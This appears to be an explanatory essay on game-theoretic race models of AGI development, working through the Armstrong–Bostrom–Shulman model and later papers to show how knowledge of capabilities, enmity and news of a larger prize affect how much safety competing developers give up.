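# Race models in which information about AGI's stakes increases risk-taking

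## What a race model is and what competitors can learn

Race models are mathematical games in which several competitors try to finish a technology first, and each can go faster by taking less care. They bear on whether learning how valuable artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be leads people to build it less safely. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes AGI as artificial intelligence whose general powers of reasoning exceed those of human beings. Other definitions use different thresholds, but the only assumptions a race model needs about the technology are that whoever gets it first gains a great deal and that whoever builds it carelessly may cause a disaster.

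Learning more about AGI's stakes can lead a government to take more risk or less. If it comes to believe that AGI would settle the balance of power, it has a reason to take bigger risks to win. But it may also come to believe that a botched AGI would ruin it along with everyone else, which gives it a reason to slow down. Which effect is stronger depends on details that are hard to keep straight in prose, so researchers use race models.

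### The parts of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race between n competitors. Each has a capability c, which is its strength in the race before it gains anything by cutting safety, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The competitor with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

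A competitor that finishes first with a working AI gets a payoff of 1, which is the prize. A disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival finishes first and its AI works, the competitor gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where competitors do not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as disaster. The stakes are the size of the prize, how bad it is to lose and how bad a disaster is.

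Each competitor's capability is a random draw from the interval between 0 and µ, the capability range. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a competitor's score, so µ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. With two competitors, the average gap in capability is a third of µ. At µ = 6 that gap is 2, which the weaker competitor can't close even by dropping all precautions. At µ = 0.3 it is 0.1, which the weaker competitor can close by cutting precautions modestly.

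Other models vary who competes and how the winner is decided. The competitors may be firms or states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has two equal players, modeled on the United States and China, but notes that private firms and smaller states may make the real game larger. Chance can also affect who wins. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between racing and a moratorium. If both pause, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. A lead of 1 then wins about 98 times in 100 if σ is 0.25, but only 56 times in 100 if σ is 4. A lower σ therefore means greater decisiveness, which is how surely a small lead in performance wins the race.

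Race models also differ in who a disaster harms. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose Safe or Unsafe in each round. Unsafe moves a company 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earns it more in that round, whatever the other company does. But it raises the risk of a setback, which can wipe out the company's own earnings only if it wins. Each company therefore bears all the harm it risks. In the 2013 race, a disaster harms the losers as well, and the winner does not take their losses into account.

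### What competitors do: Nash equilibrium

The standard prediction for such a game is a Nash equilibrium, in which no competitor would gain by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. This outcome can still be bad for all of them.

Take two competitors of equal capability, with e = 1, playing by the 2013 rules. Let each choose between full safety (s = 1) and a shortcut (s = 0.6, so a 40% chance of disaster if it wins). If both choose alike, a coin toss settles the race. If only one takes the shortcut, that one wins. A competitor's expected payoffs are:

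| Own choice | Rival chooses full safety | Rival takes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Full safety | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each competitor does better by taking the shortcut, whatever the other does, so both take it. This is the only equilibrium, and it leaves each with 0.3 when both could have had 0.5. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the rivalry between states this way. A state that pauses alone loses security relative to its opponent, so in equilibrium every state cuts its alignment effort to the minimum it can tolerate.

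But this conclusion depends on the enmity. When e = 0.5, a rival's success is worth something. If both competitors are careful, each gets 0.75, and one that takes the shortcut alone gets only 0.6, so careful play by both is now an equilibrium. Taking the shortcut is also an equilibrium, because each gets 0.45 if both take it, and one that switches to careful play alone gets 0.3. Each competitor will be careful if it expects the other to be, so the problem is whether they trust each other.

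Some heads of AI companies describe their own position similarly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts a January 2026 exchange about whether Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that he would prefer a joint pause, and added that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get.

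### When competitors know different things

The table assumes that both competitors know they are equally strong. Real competitors often do not know how strong their rivals are. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues noted in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that once firms differ in efficiency, it is no longer reasonable to assume that each knows its rivals' payoffs. They pointed to John Harsanyi's work from the 1960s, which showed how to analyse games in which players have private knowledge. The solution to such a game is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each competitor has a rule that specifies one choice for each thing it might privately know. Given its rivals' rules, each competitor's own rule gives it the best average result across the kinds of rivals it might face.

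This example again uses e = 1 and the shortcut of 0.6. Each competitor is strong or weak with equal probability and knows only its own type. A strong competitor leads a weak one by 0.5, and the shortcut adds only 0.4, so a strong competitor always beats a weak one.

A strong competitor faces a weak rival half the time and beats that rival whether or not it takes the shortcut. If strong rivals are careful, it averages 0.75 by being careful and 0.6 by taking the shortcut. If strong rivals take the shortcut, it averages 0.5 by being careful and 0.45 by taking the shortcut, so it is careful in either case. A weak competitor can win only against another weak one, where the table applies, so it takes the shortcut. Disaster is possible only when both competitors are weak, which happens a quarter of the time. Its probability is then 0.4, so the overall risk is 10%.

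If each competitor can see the other's strength, they face the situation in the table again whenever they are equally strong or equally weak, and both take the shortcut. They are equal half the time, so the risk is 20%, double what it is without this knowledge.

But with a milder shortcut (s = 0.8), the order reverses. A strong competitor that cannot see its rival does better by always taking the shortcut (0.8 against 0.75, or 0.6 against 0.5), and so does a weak one, so the risk is 20% in every race. If they can see each other, a strong competitor facing a weak one does not take the shortcut, and the risk falls to 10%. This toy example uses numbers chosen to illustrate the point, but it is a reason not to expect information to change risk in the same direction in every case.

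### Five things a competitor may learn

"Information" can mean at least five things in these models: a competitor's own capability, its rivals' capability, the size of the prize, the size of the danger, and what rivals are doing now. The models reach different results partly because they vary different kinds of information.

Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which competitors know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's, and find that it is safest when they know nobody's. Writing in 2013, they explain that a team might not know its own capability because organisations know what resources and knowledge they have, but not how hard AI is or which routes lead there. The prize in the model is always 1 and every competitor knows it, so the result doesn't show what happens when competitors learn that winning matters more than they had thought.

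In an older model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a larger prize makes competition fiercer between firms that are nearly level. Two firms work towards a patent at either a slow, cheap pace or a fast, expensive one. When they are level, raising the patent's value makes them keep up the expensive pace over a longer stretch of the race. When one firm is a step behind, a higher value makes it stay in over a wider range, and the leader works harder against it. When one is two or more steps behind, raising the value changes nothing, because that firm has already dropped out. However, these firms know the patent's value from the start, and the worst they can do is waste money.

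*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) focuses on the size of the danger. In its model, two firms develop a technology while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Unrestrained racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is low. If the hazard is high, restraint is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not. This gives some reason to think that beliefs about the danger matter as well as beliefs about the prize. But the comparison is between worlds with different hazards that the firms already understand, so it doesn't quite show how firms would respond to news about the hazard.

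How capable a rival is and what it is doing now are separate facts, since a very capable rival may have paused. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms decide when to stop. If each is slow enough to detect that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops.

Real news tends to convey several of these items at once. A laboratory that announces a system able to do much of its own research tells rivals how far along it is, suggests that its approach works, and makes the prize look closer. The announcement may also make the danger look closer, depending on what else it contains. A model that varies only one of these items can isolate that item's effect, but it cannot show the effect of the whole announcement.

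### Information hazards

Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that can cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sets false information aside because its dangers are familiar.

His types differ in how much information must be disclosed to create the hazard. A data hazard requires specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard requires only a general idea, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb. An attention hazard requires no new information. It arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public, which saves others the trouble of searching for it. Publicity about AGI's value seems closest to an attention hazard. I. J. Good was writing about the first "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, so a report on the subject today draws attention to the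 idea more than it reveals it.

In most of these examples, information does harm by giving somebody an ability. In a race, it can also do harm just by changing which choice is in a competitor's interest. Bostrom gives a similar case from the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver may gain by wearing a blindfold, since the other driver can see that he is unable to swerve in time. Armstrong and colleagues present their finding as another information hazard, in which ignorance would benefit the whole field rather than one competitor.

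Bostrom says his aim is to catalogue the harms of information, and he leaves open how they compare with its benefits, so none of this is a case for secrecy. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable.

### From patents to a shared disaster

Economists studied races long before anyone applied race models to AI. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled identical firms that each invest once in the hope of making the earliest discovery. With more rivals, each firm spends less, but the first discovery still comes sooner and the firms together spend more than is good for society. No firm can get ahead in that model. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that when past work counts, even a tiny head start can drive a rival out, unless the rival has some way to leapfrog, such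 as a lucky breakthrough or a period of progress that the leader cannot see. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) and Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, both found that under uncertainty the leader tries harder than the laggard, and effort rises as the gap closes. A laggard can quit a patent race, but quitting does not protect it from a shared disaster, because the leader's haste endangers it too. Each competitor also bears only part of the hazard that its own speed adds, which Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls the hazard externality, and so it goes faster than the competitors would choose together. But the risk of a shared disaster also gives even the leader a selfish reason to hold back,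 which a patent race does not.

### Three views of information

One view is that information makes a race more dangerous, because competitors who can see how close it is cut safety to win. The main support for this view is the 2013 model, in which even the smallest lead wins outright. A second view is that the effect depends on what decides the race. If luck matters more than it does in the 2013 model, the same knowledge may reduce the danger. A third view is that transparency lowers the danger, because a firm that can see its rival stop has less to fear from stopping too.

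## The 2013–2016 model: why knowing capabilities raises risk

Armstrong and colleagues model one race and vary only what the competitors know about capability. For each case, they calculate how much safety the competitors choose, then average the risk of disaster over all the capabilities that could be randomly assigned. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published the work as a technical report in October 2013, and *AI & Society* published it as an article in 2016.

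### What a competitor gains by winning

As before, the competitor with the highest score, c − s, wins out of n competitors, and the winner's technology works with probability s. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The competitors' capabilities are independent of one another.

Winning with safety s is therefore worth s on average, and losing to a rival with safety s is worth (1 − e)s, so a competitor gains es by overtaking an equally careful rival. Most of the results come from weighing this gain against the extra risk of disaster.

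Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that the disaster in this model could be an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology, rather than the end of the world, because a ban would also leave every competitor with nothing.

In the model, each competitor chooses its level of safety once and cannot revise it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real competitors might reach the same outcome gradually, each repeatedly cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

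### Safety when nobody knows anything

A competitor that knows nobody's capability, including its own, can base its choice of s only on the rules. Since all competitors are in this position, Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which every competitor chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one competitor cuts its safety by a small amount, ε.

- Its score rises by ε, so it overtakes its best rival if that rival was ahead by less than ε. The chance of this is about ε/µ, because capabilities are spread over a range of width µ. Overtaking is worth es, so the expected benefit is εes/µ.
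- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In that case its technology is now less likely to work, by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, since otherwise each competitor would want to change its safety level. This gives s = µ/(en). Safety can't exceed 1, so the competitors take every precaution once µ reaches en.

With two competitors, e = 1 and µ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5. Cutting safety by another 0.01 would raise a competitor's chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.005. The competitor would also lose 0.01 in the half of races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005.

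### Safety when competitors know only their own capability

A competitor that knows its own capability, x, can choose its level of safety accordingly. Armstrong and colleagues assume that stronger competitors still finish with higher scores, because if extra capability made a competitor less likely to win, it would do better to discard some. The strongest competitor therefore always wins, so a competitor with capability x wins with probability (x/µ)^(n−1), the probability that all n − 1 rivals are weaker.

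How much a competitor risks by cutting safety now depends on x. A weak competitor will probably lose whatever it does, so the extra risk it takes rarely matters. A strong competitor that makes the same cut endangers a victory it probably already had.

The benefit of cutting safety also rises. Stronger competitors are more careful, which lowers their scores, so scores are closer together than capabilities are. A competitor that cuts safety slightly therefore overtakes more rivals than it would if everybody were equally careful.

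When the benefit and the cost are equal, es(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

With two competitors and e = 1, this becomes s = x/2. If µ = 1, a competitor with capability 0.8 chooses a safety of 0.4, and one with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1. The weaker competitor loses only 0.002 from cutting safety by a further 0.01, because it wins just a fifth of the time.

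### Safety when everyone knows everything

When every competitor knows everyone's capabilities, only the two strongest competitors matter. Let Δ be the leader's margin over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning is therefore worth at most just under s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s.

The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, because any more would make overtaking worthwhile for the runner-up. If the leader's margin is at least e, it chooses full safety.

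For example, let e = 0.5 and let the leader be ahead by 0.3. The leader chooses a safety of 0.6. To win, the runner-up would have to choose a safety below 0.3, and winning that way would be worth just under 0.3. Losing to the leader is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, so the runner-up stays behind. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader would choose a safety of 0.2, and a disaster would be 80% likely.

In the full model, two competitors with exactly equal capability drop all their precautions, and disaster is certain. Each can reduce safety by any amount, and cutting slightly more than an equal rival guarantees a win, so mutual caution is not an equilibrium. In the earlier example, careful play by both sides was also an equilibrium at e = 0.5, because the only shortcut available was one large cut in safety.

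### How likely disaster is

The risk of disaster is 1 − s for the winner, averaged over all possible draws of capability. Armstrong and colleagues obtain these formulas:

| Information | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Private | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1)µ^n] |
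| Public | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)^(n+1) / [e(n + 1)µ^n] |

For two competitors, the formulas give these risks:

| Enmity (e) | Capability range (µ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
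| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

These percentages are useful for comparing the columns, not as forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for a real race and the safety scale is an abstraction.

### Why ignorance is safest

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, because each kind of knowledge gives some competitors a new reason to gamble.

With private information, competitors take risks when they know they are weak, meaning that their capability is below en − e + 1. A weak competitor has little to lose by cutting its precautions, since it will win only if its rivals are even weaker. Few competitors are that weak if µ is large, but if µ is small they all are, so they all take some risk.

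In this model, learning its own capability doesn't make even the strongest possible competitor more careful. That competitor chooses a safety of µ/(en − e + 1), which is never higher than the µ/(en) it would choose in ignorance. It has more to lose by cutting its precautions, but also more to gain, because its rivals' scores are bunched just behind it. At e = 1 these two effects cancel out for the strongest competitor, and at lower enmity the second is larger. So private knowledge makes no competitor safer and makes most of them less safe, unless µ is so large that they would take full precautions anyway.

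With public information, even a very capable leader may take large risks if the runner-up is close behind, because the runner-up could overtake it by taking slightly larger ones. A leader that can see it is far ahead can be more careful than it would be without information. With e = 1 and µ = 1, this happens in the quarter of races where the margin, and therefore the leader's safety, is more than 0.5. But close races are more common, and the average risk is 67%, compared with 50% without information.

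A competitor that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, can't tell whether it is weak or whether a rival is close. It has to choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in, including those in which it would have won comfortably. At µ = 2 and e = 1, this leads both competitors to take full precautions. The leader's margin in capability is less than 1 in three races out of four, and when the competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts some precautions in all of those races.

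Even when competitors know nothing about capability, the risk is 75% at µ = 0.5 and e = 1, because they know that a small cut in safety is likely to decide the race.

### When public knowledge is safer than private knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more competitors know about each other's capabilities and their own. They qualify this claim in the body of the report. In their table, at e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public information. In this race, if competitors already know their own capabilities, also learning each other's lowers the risk.

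This is because lower enmity raises safety much more when information is public. Halving e from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety, Δ/e, up to the maximum. With two competitors and private information, the same change raises safety from x/2 to x/1.5, an increase of only a third.

When enmity is almost zero, the difference becomes extreme. At e = 0.01 and µ = 1, the risk with two competitors is 1% with public information but 34% with private information. Even competitors that hardly mind losing have a reason to race when information is private. They still want to avoid a disaster, and a competitor's weaker rivals are more reckless than it is, so it cuts its own precautions partly to stop them from winning.

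A large capability range has the opposite effect. With private information, a disaster requires a weak winner, so every competitor must be weak, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µ^n. With public information, a disaster can happen whenever the two strongest competitors are close in capability, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to 1/µ. At e = 1 and µ = 10, two competitors face a risk of about 1% with private information and 10% with public information.

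For two competitors, the formulas imply that public information is safer than private information below a threshold value of µ and more dangerous above it. The threshold is 5/3 at e = 0.5 and about 2.2 at e = 0.25. At e = 1, the two are equally dangerous up to µ = 1, and private information is safer above that.

Although their paper gave rise to the warning about information, Armstrong and colleagues would encourage competitors to share more when µ and enmity are low, and to keep private knowledge secret when either is higher. They add that such secrecy can make it harder to build the trust competitors may need to reach an agreement.

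### Capability range, enmity and the number of competitors

A larger capability range (µ) lowers the risk in all three cases, because cutting precautions is less tempting when it gives only a small advantage. When µ is close to zero, capability hardly matters and the only equilibrium is to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change µ, since it depends largely on the technology. Their best suggestion is to steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little reward.

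Lower enmity also reduces the risk in every case, and "Racing to the Precipice" sees more room for action here. It suggests building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Some of these steps could do more than lower enmity, because competitors that coordinate might agree to leave the equilibrium and all take more precautions than any of them would alone.

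The number of competitors has a less regular effect. These are the risks at e = 0.5:

| Capability range (µ) | Competitors | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

With public information, more competitors always make the race more dangerous, since the two strongest are likely to be closer in capability. With no information, they also make it more dangerous unless µ is large enough that everyone takes full precautions anyway. But with private information and a large µ, going from two competitors to five lowers the risk slightly, because the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two. However, each competitor in a larger field needs a higher capability before it takes full precautions, and this effect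 outweighs the first when µ is small.

At e = 0.5, the switch comes at about µ = 3.8, where the risk is already only about 5%. By µ = 6, the risk is 0.5% with five competitors and 2.1% with two. The exception therefore appears only in races that are already fairly safe. Armstrong and colleagues prefer encouraging groups to merge, and say that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations. Splitting them up would also require some way to stop the separated groups from remembering each other's capabilities.

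### Do competitors still not know their own capability?

Much of the argument that information raises risk depends on the no-information column, so it matters whether any real competitors are in that position. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approaches would work.

Only differences in capability affect who wins. If AI turns out to be harder for everyone by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so a competitor can know that it leads without knowing how hard AI is to build. But a competitor that doesn't know which approach will work can't be sure it leads, because if its rivals have bet on other approaches, it could be far ahead or far behind.

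Uncertainty about the route to AGI seems a weaker point in 2026. Gan models frontier labs that all use computing power as their main input for building stronger AI models. He studies the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. He assumes this takes 18 months at full speed, as a scenario rather than an estimate, and repeats his main results with periods from 9 to 36 months. A lab in this position can form some idea of its standing from its computing power and what its own systems can do. It may still be badly wrong about how much time is left, but labs on a similar route largely share that uncertainty.

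The route to AGI may be less settled than it looks, and some lab may find it has been on the wrong one. Still, leading developers today are probably closer to having private information than to having none, and what they publish moves them partway towards public information. If so, decisions about disclosure should rest on comparing private with public information, and the model gives no single answer about which is safer. The claim that ignorance is safest would then describe a condition that competitors have already left and can't easily return to.

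### How people received the model

Bostrom included a version of the race in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 post for an online reading group on the book, pointed out that Bostrom had described precautions only as a penalty on performance. If precautions did nothing else, nobody would take any, even without rivals. But a winner wants a technology that works, so in many such models competition leaves some safety, though less than people would want. This fits the 2013 formulas, in which safety falls to zero only in limiting cases, such as when two rivals can see that they are exactly level.

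The same post includes a broader objection from Miles Brundage. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and was mainly useful for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models. In particular, he doubted that safety and capability trade off against each other. Customers might reward careful companies, many researchers might care about safety for its own sake, and an AI that has to work closely with people might need to be safe to be useful.

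If Brundage is right, the model overstates the danger, because precautions that slow development less would mean a larger µ and so less risk in all three cases. One commenter replied that policy should focus on situations where developers have bad incentives, since the others need less help. That may be a good reason to study the trade-off between safety and speed, but it does not show how large the trade-off is. The model requires only that some precautions slow development, though its risk figures depend heavily on how much they slow it.

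Armstrong and colleagues added a final sentence to the 2016 version of the abstract, saying that their results, if they persist in "more realistic models and analysis," point to ways of making AI development safer. One obvious rule to make more realistic is that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop that rule in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, so that a small lead only improves the odds of winning.

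Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was similarly cautious about what the model shows. It concluded that openness about capabilities has a mixed effect. Openness helps society oversee AI and adapt to it, and better forecasts of the danger could bring more investment in solutions, but in some models it makes the race worse. A note calls the 2016 article "one simple model" in which transparency about capabilities would be expected to increase the danger, even if it revealed nothing that helps rivals build AI. This slightly overstates what the formulas show. Transparency increases the danger compared with nobody knowing anything about capabilities, but if competitors already know their own, it does so only when µ is large enough.

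Bostrom distinguishes this from openness about algorithms and source code, which he expects to bring competitors closer together by giving them all the same ideas. In the model, that means a smaller µ, and so a higher risk in all three cases. A developer that publishes a benchmark score therefore lets rivals see where they stand, whereas one that publishes its training code helps them catch up.

Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about sharing research. In his model, if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Anything one lab discovers also advances every other lab, so no lab can gain a lead, and each bears the full danger that its own research adds. In the 2013 model, by contrast, equal competitors can still win by cutting precautions, so equality makes them more reckless. Gan notes that real releases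 fall short of those in his model, because they come late, labs keep some research private, and findings also reach foreign rivals. Partial sharing might leave labs close together but still able to pull ahead, which is the situation that worries Bostrom.

### The prize never changes

The prize is the same in all three cases, and competitors know exactly how much danger each cut in safety brings. They can learn only who is likely to win. News of a larger prize could still make this race more dangerous, for instance by raising enmity if competitors came to see a rival's victory as worse, but that would need a separate argument.

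## How news of a larger prize changes the race

A larger prize gives competitors more reason to cut back on safety and gives outsiders more reason to join the race. Together, these two effects are the strongest reason to think that publicity about AGI's value raises the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues set the prize to 1 as a unit of measurement. Converting that unit back into what competitors stand to gain and lose shows how news about the prize would change the model's results.

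### From stakes to enmity

Suppose a competitor values winning at W, losing to a rival whose technology works at L, and disaster at D. These values measure how much the competitor cares about each outcome, not sums of money. If a company doubles its estimate of its profits from AGI, its W may therefore grow by a smaller factor.

A competitor's choice depends only on how its options compare, so it makes the same choice if the same amount is subtracted from all three values, or if all three are divided by the same positive number. Subtracting D and then dividing by W − D makes disaster worth 0, winning worth 1, and losing worth (L − D)/(W − D). Armstrong and colleagues write the value of losing as 1 − e, so:

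e = (W − L)/(W − D)

Enmity is therefore a competitor's loss from coming second divided by its loss from winning and causing a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues don't state this formula, but it follows from how they scale their payoffs. They also don't report the figures below, which are calculated from their model.

In this example, two competitors have a capability range of µ = 1, and D = 0 throughout. (A worse disaster would lower D and so reduce enmity.) At first, both think winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 50. Then they learn that winning is worth 200.

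| What competitors believe | W | L | Enmity (e) | Risk, no information | Risk, private | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| The winner keeps the whole gain | 200 | 50 | 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| Losers get half of the gain | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Losers gain as much as the winner | 200 | 150 | 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

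If the winner keeps the whole gain, the race becomes more dangerous whatever competitors know about capability. With public information, for example, a leader ahead by 0.3 has to cut its safety from 0.6 to 0.4 to stop the runner-up from overtaking.

The jump from 0% to 33% overstates how sensitive competitors without information usually are. The example starts exactly at the point where they stop taking full precautions, so any increase in enmity adds risk. The effect is also smaller when capability matters more. At µ = 3, the same news raises the risk from 8% to 11% with private information and from 16% to 23% with public information, but leaves it at zero with no information.

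The model also limits how much damage a larger prize can do. However large W becomes, enmity can't exceed 1 as long as losing is no worse than disaster. At µ = 1 the risks can't go above 50%, 67% and 67%, so with public information the first doubling of the prize causes more than half of the possible increase in risk. A competitor that already thinks losing is as bad as disaster doesn't respond to a larger prize, since its enmity is 1 at any prize. Publicity would most affect competitors that had not been very worried about coming second.

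### Exclusive advantage and shared benefit

In the last row of the table, the same doubling of the prize makes the race safer. The effect depends on how much of the increase competitors expect to receive if they lose. Enmity rises if they expect less than a fraction 1 − e of the increase (half, when e = 0.5) and falls if they expect more.

News about AGI's value can therefore have opposite effects. A report that AGI would settle the balance of power raises W and may well lower L. If L falls to 0 while W rises to 200, enmity rises to 1. A report that AGI would cure diseases everywhere raises both W and L. The race can become more dangerous even if the prize looks no larger. If W stays at 100 and L falls from 50 to 25, enmity is again 0.75, so a warning about the consequences of falling behind can do as much harm as a claim that the prize has doubled.

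Bova and colleagues support the hopeful half of this argument. To the 2013 model they add a windfall clause, which requires the winner to give a share τ of its prize to good causes. Losers value those causes too, so the gap between winning and losing shrinks. If competitors consider the donation d times as bad as a disaster, with d less than 1, the clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). For d = 0.4, pledging about 45% of the prize would lower enmity from 0.75 back to 0.5, undoing the effect of the doubled prize in the example.

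Such a pledge works only if competitors believe it. Bova and colleagues note that a winner might gain enough power to disrupt legal proceedings and break its pledge. They suggest an agreement that takes effect only if every competitor signs, and they find that firms have most to gain from joining when the race is most dangerous. This finding is encouraging, but it concerns only the decision to sign. Announcing that AGI will benefit everyone gives a competitor no reason to expect a share from a hostile rival.

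The loser's payoff also depends on how long the winner's lead lasts. A report from RAND describes two views. In the first, rivals can invest, imitate and shift resources, so an early lead in AGI wears away, and the main uncertainty is how fast. In the second, AGI may differ from earlier general-purpose technologies in ways that make the lead permanent. L is fairly close to W in the first view and far below it in the second. Evidence about how quickly AGI would spread could therefore change the race as much as evidence about what it can do.

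Claims about the prize may also be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing may overestimate its upside, and that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race, which further reduces the value of racing. If the advantage is exaggerated, the publicity spreads a mistake, and correcting it would lower enmity. This supports accurate publicity, but the hazard remains if the large estimates are right.

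### One convinced competitor may be enough

In the calculation above, every competitor hears the news and believes it. In reality, one government might conclude that AGI is decisive while another dismisses the idea. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the sceptics don't moderate the race.

In Polborn's model, each competitor chooses how few restrictions to put on a risky technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger and improve the competitor's odds of winning, but they also make a disaster more likely. The least restrained competitor determines that risk for everyone. A competitor gets −1 in a disaster, 0 if it survives but loses, and π if it wins. If π is 0.1, a competitor would accept one extra percentage point of disaster risk to gain ten percentage points in its chance of winning. The corresponding enmity is π/(1 + π), or about 0.09.

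If one competitor is less restrained than the rest, it alone sets the risk. The others' extra caution then lowers their chance of winning without making them safer, so they loosen their restrictions until they match it. In any pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), all competitors choose the same level of restraint, and the one that values winning most determines which levels are possible.

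Polborn gives a formula for the risk in the safest equilibrium when risk rises in direct proportion to the loosening. Suppose there are two competitors, and one that is twice as strong as its rival has 8 to 1 odds of winning. The risk is 6.7% if the more eager competitor has π = 0.1. If news doubles that competitor's π to 0.2, the risk rises to 12%, even if the other competitor stays at 0.1 or places no value on winning.

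Polborn uses Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, to illustrate a valuation of nothing. When Compton heard that an atomic bomb might make the ocean explode, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run the risk. He later decided to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million. In Polborn's model, even a competitor that shared Compton's first reaction would match a bolder rival, because holding back alone would not reduce the danger.

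This makes publicity look more dangerous than it does in the 2013 model, where every competitor has the same enmity. A message could raise the risk even if it persuaded almost none of its audience. But the result assumes that loosening restrictions costs nothing. Polborn adds that if the dangerous activity also takes money, competitors that care much less about winning may not go as far as the most eager one. AGI development is expensive, so a sceptical competitor probably wouldn't match an enthusiast's spending, although it might still copy a decision to skip a safety test.

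### Competitors drawn in by the prize

A larger prize can also change who competes. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. Only the most competitive teams take part, and Naudé and Dimitri expect there to be few of them because AGI is so hard to build. They recommend taxing AI, partly because a tax would reduce what contestants can win. Publicity that raises the expected prize has the opposite effect, so it may draw in a team that had judged the cost too high.

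The model also includes an intermediate prize, a reward available before anyone reaches AGI. This prize raises investment in research, which improves the quality of the eventual AGI but also makes it more likely that somebody builds one. More effort is therefore partly beneficial in the model, whereas it would be purely harmful if all of it were diverted from safety.

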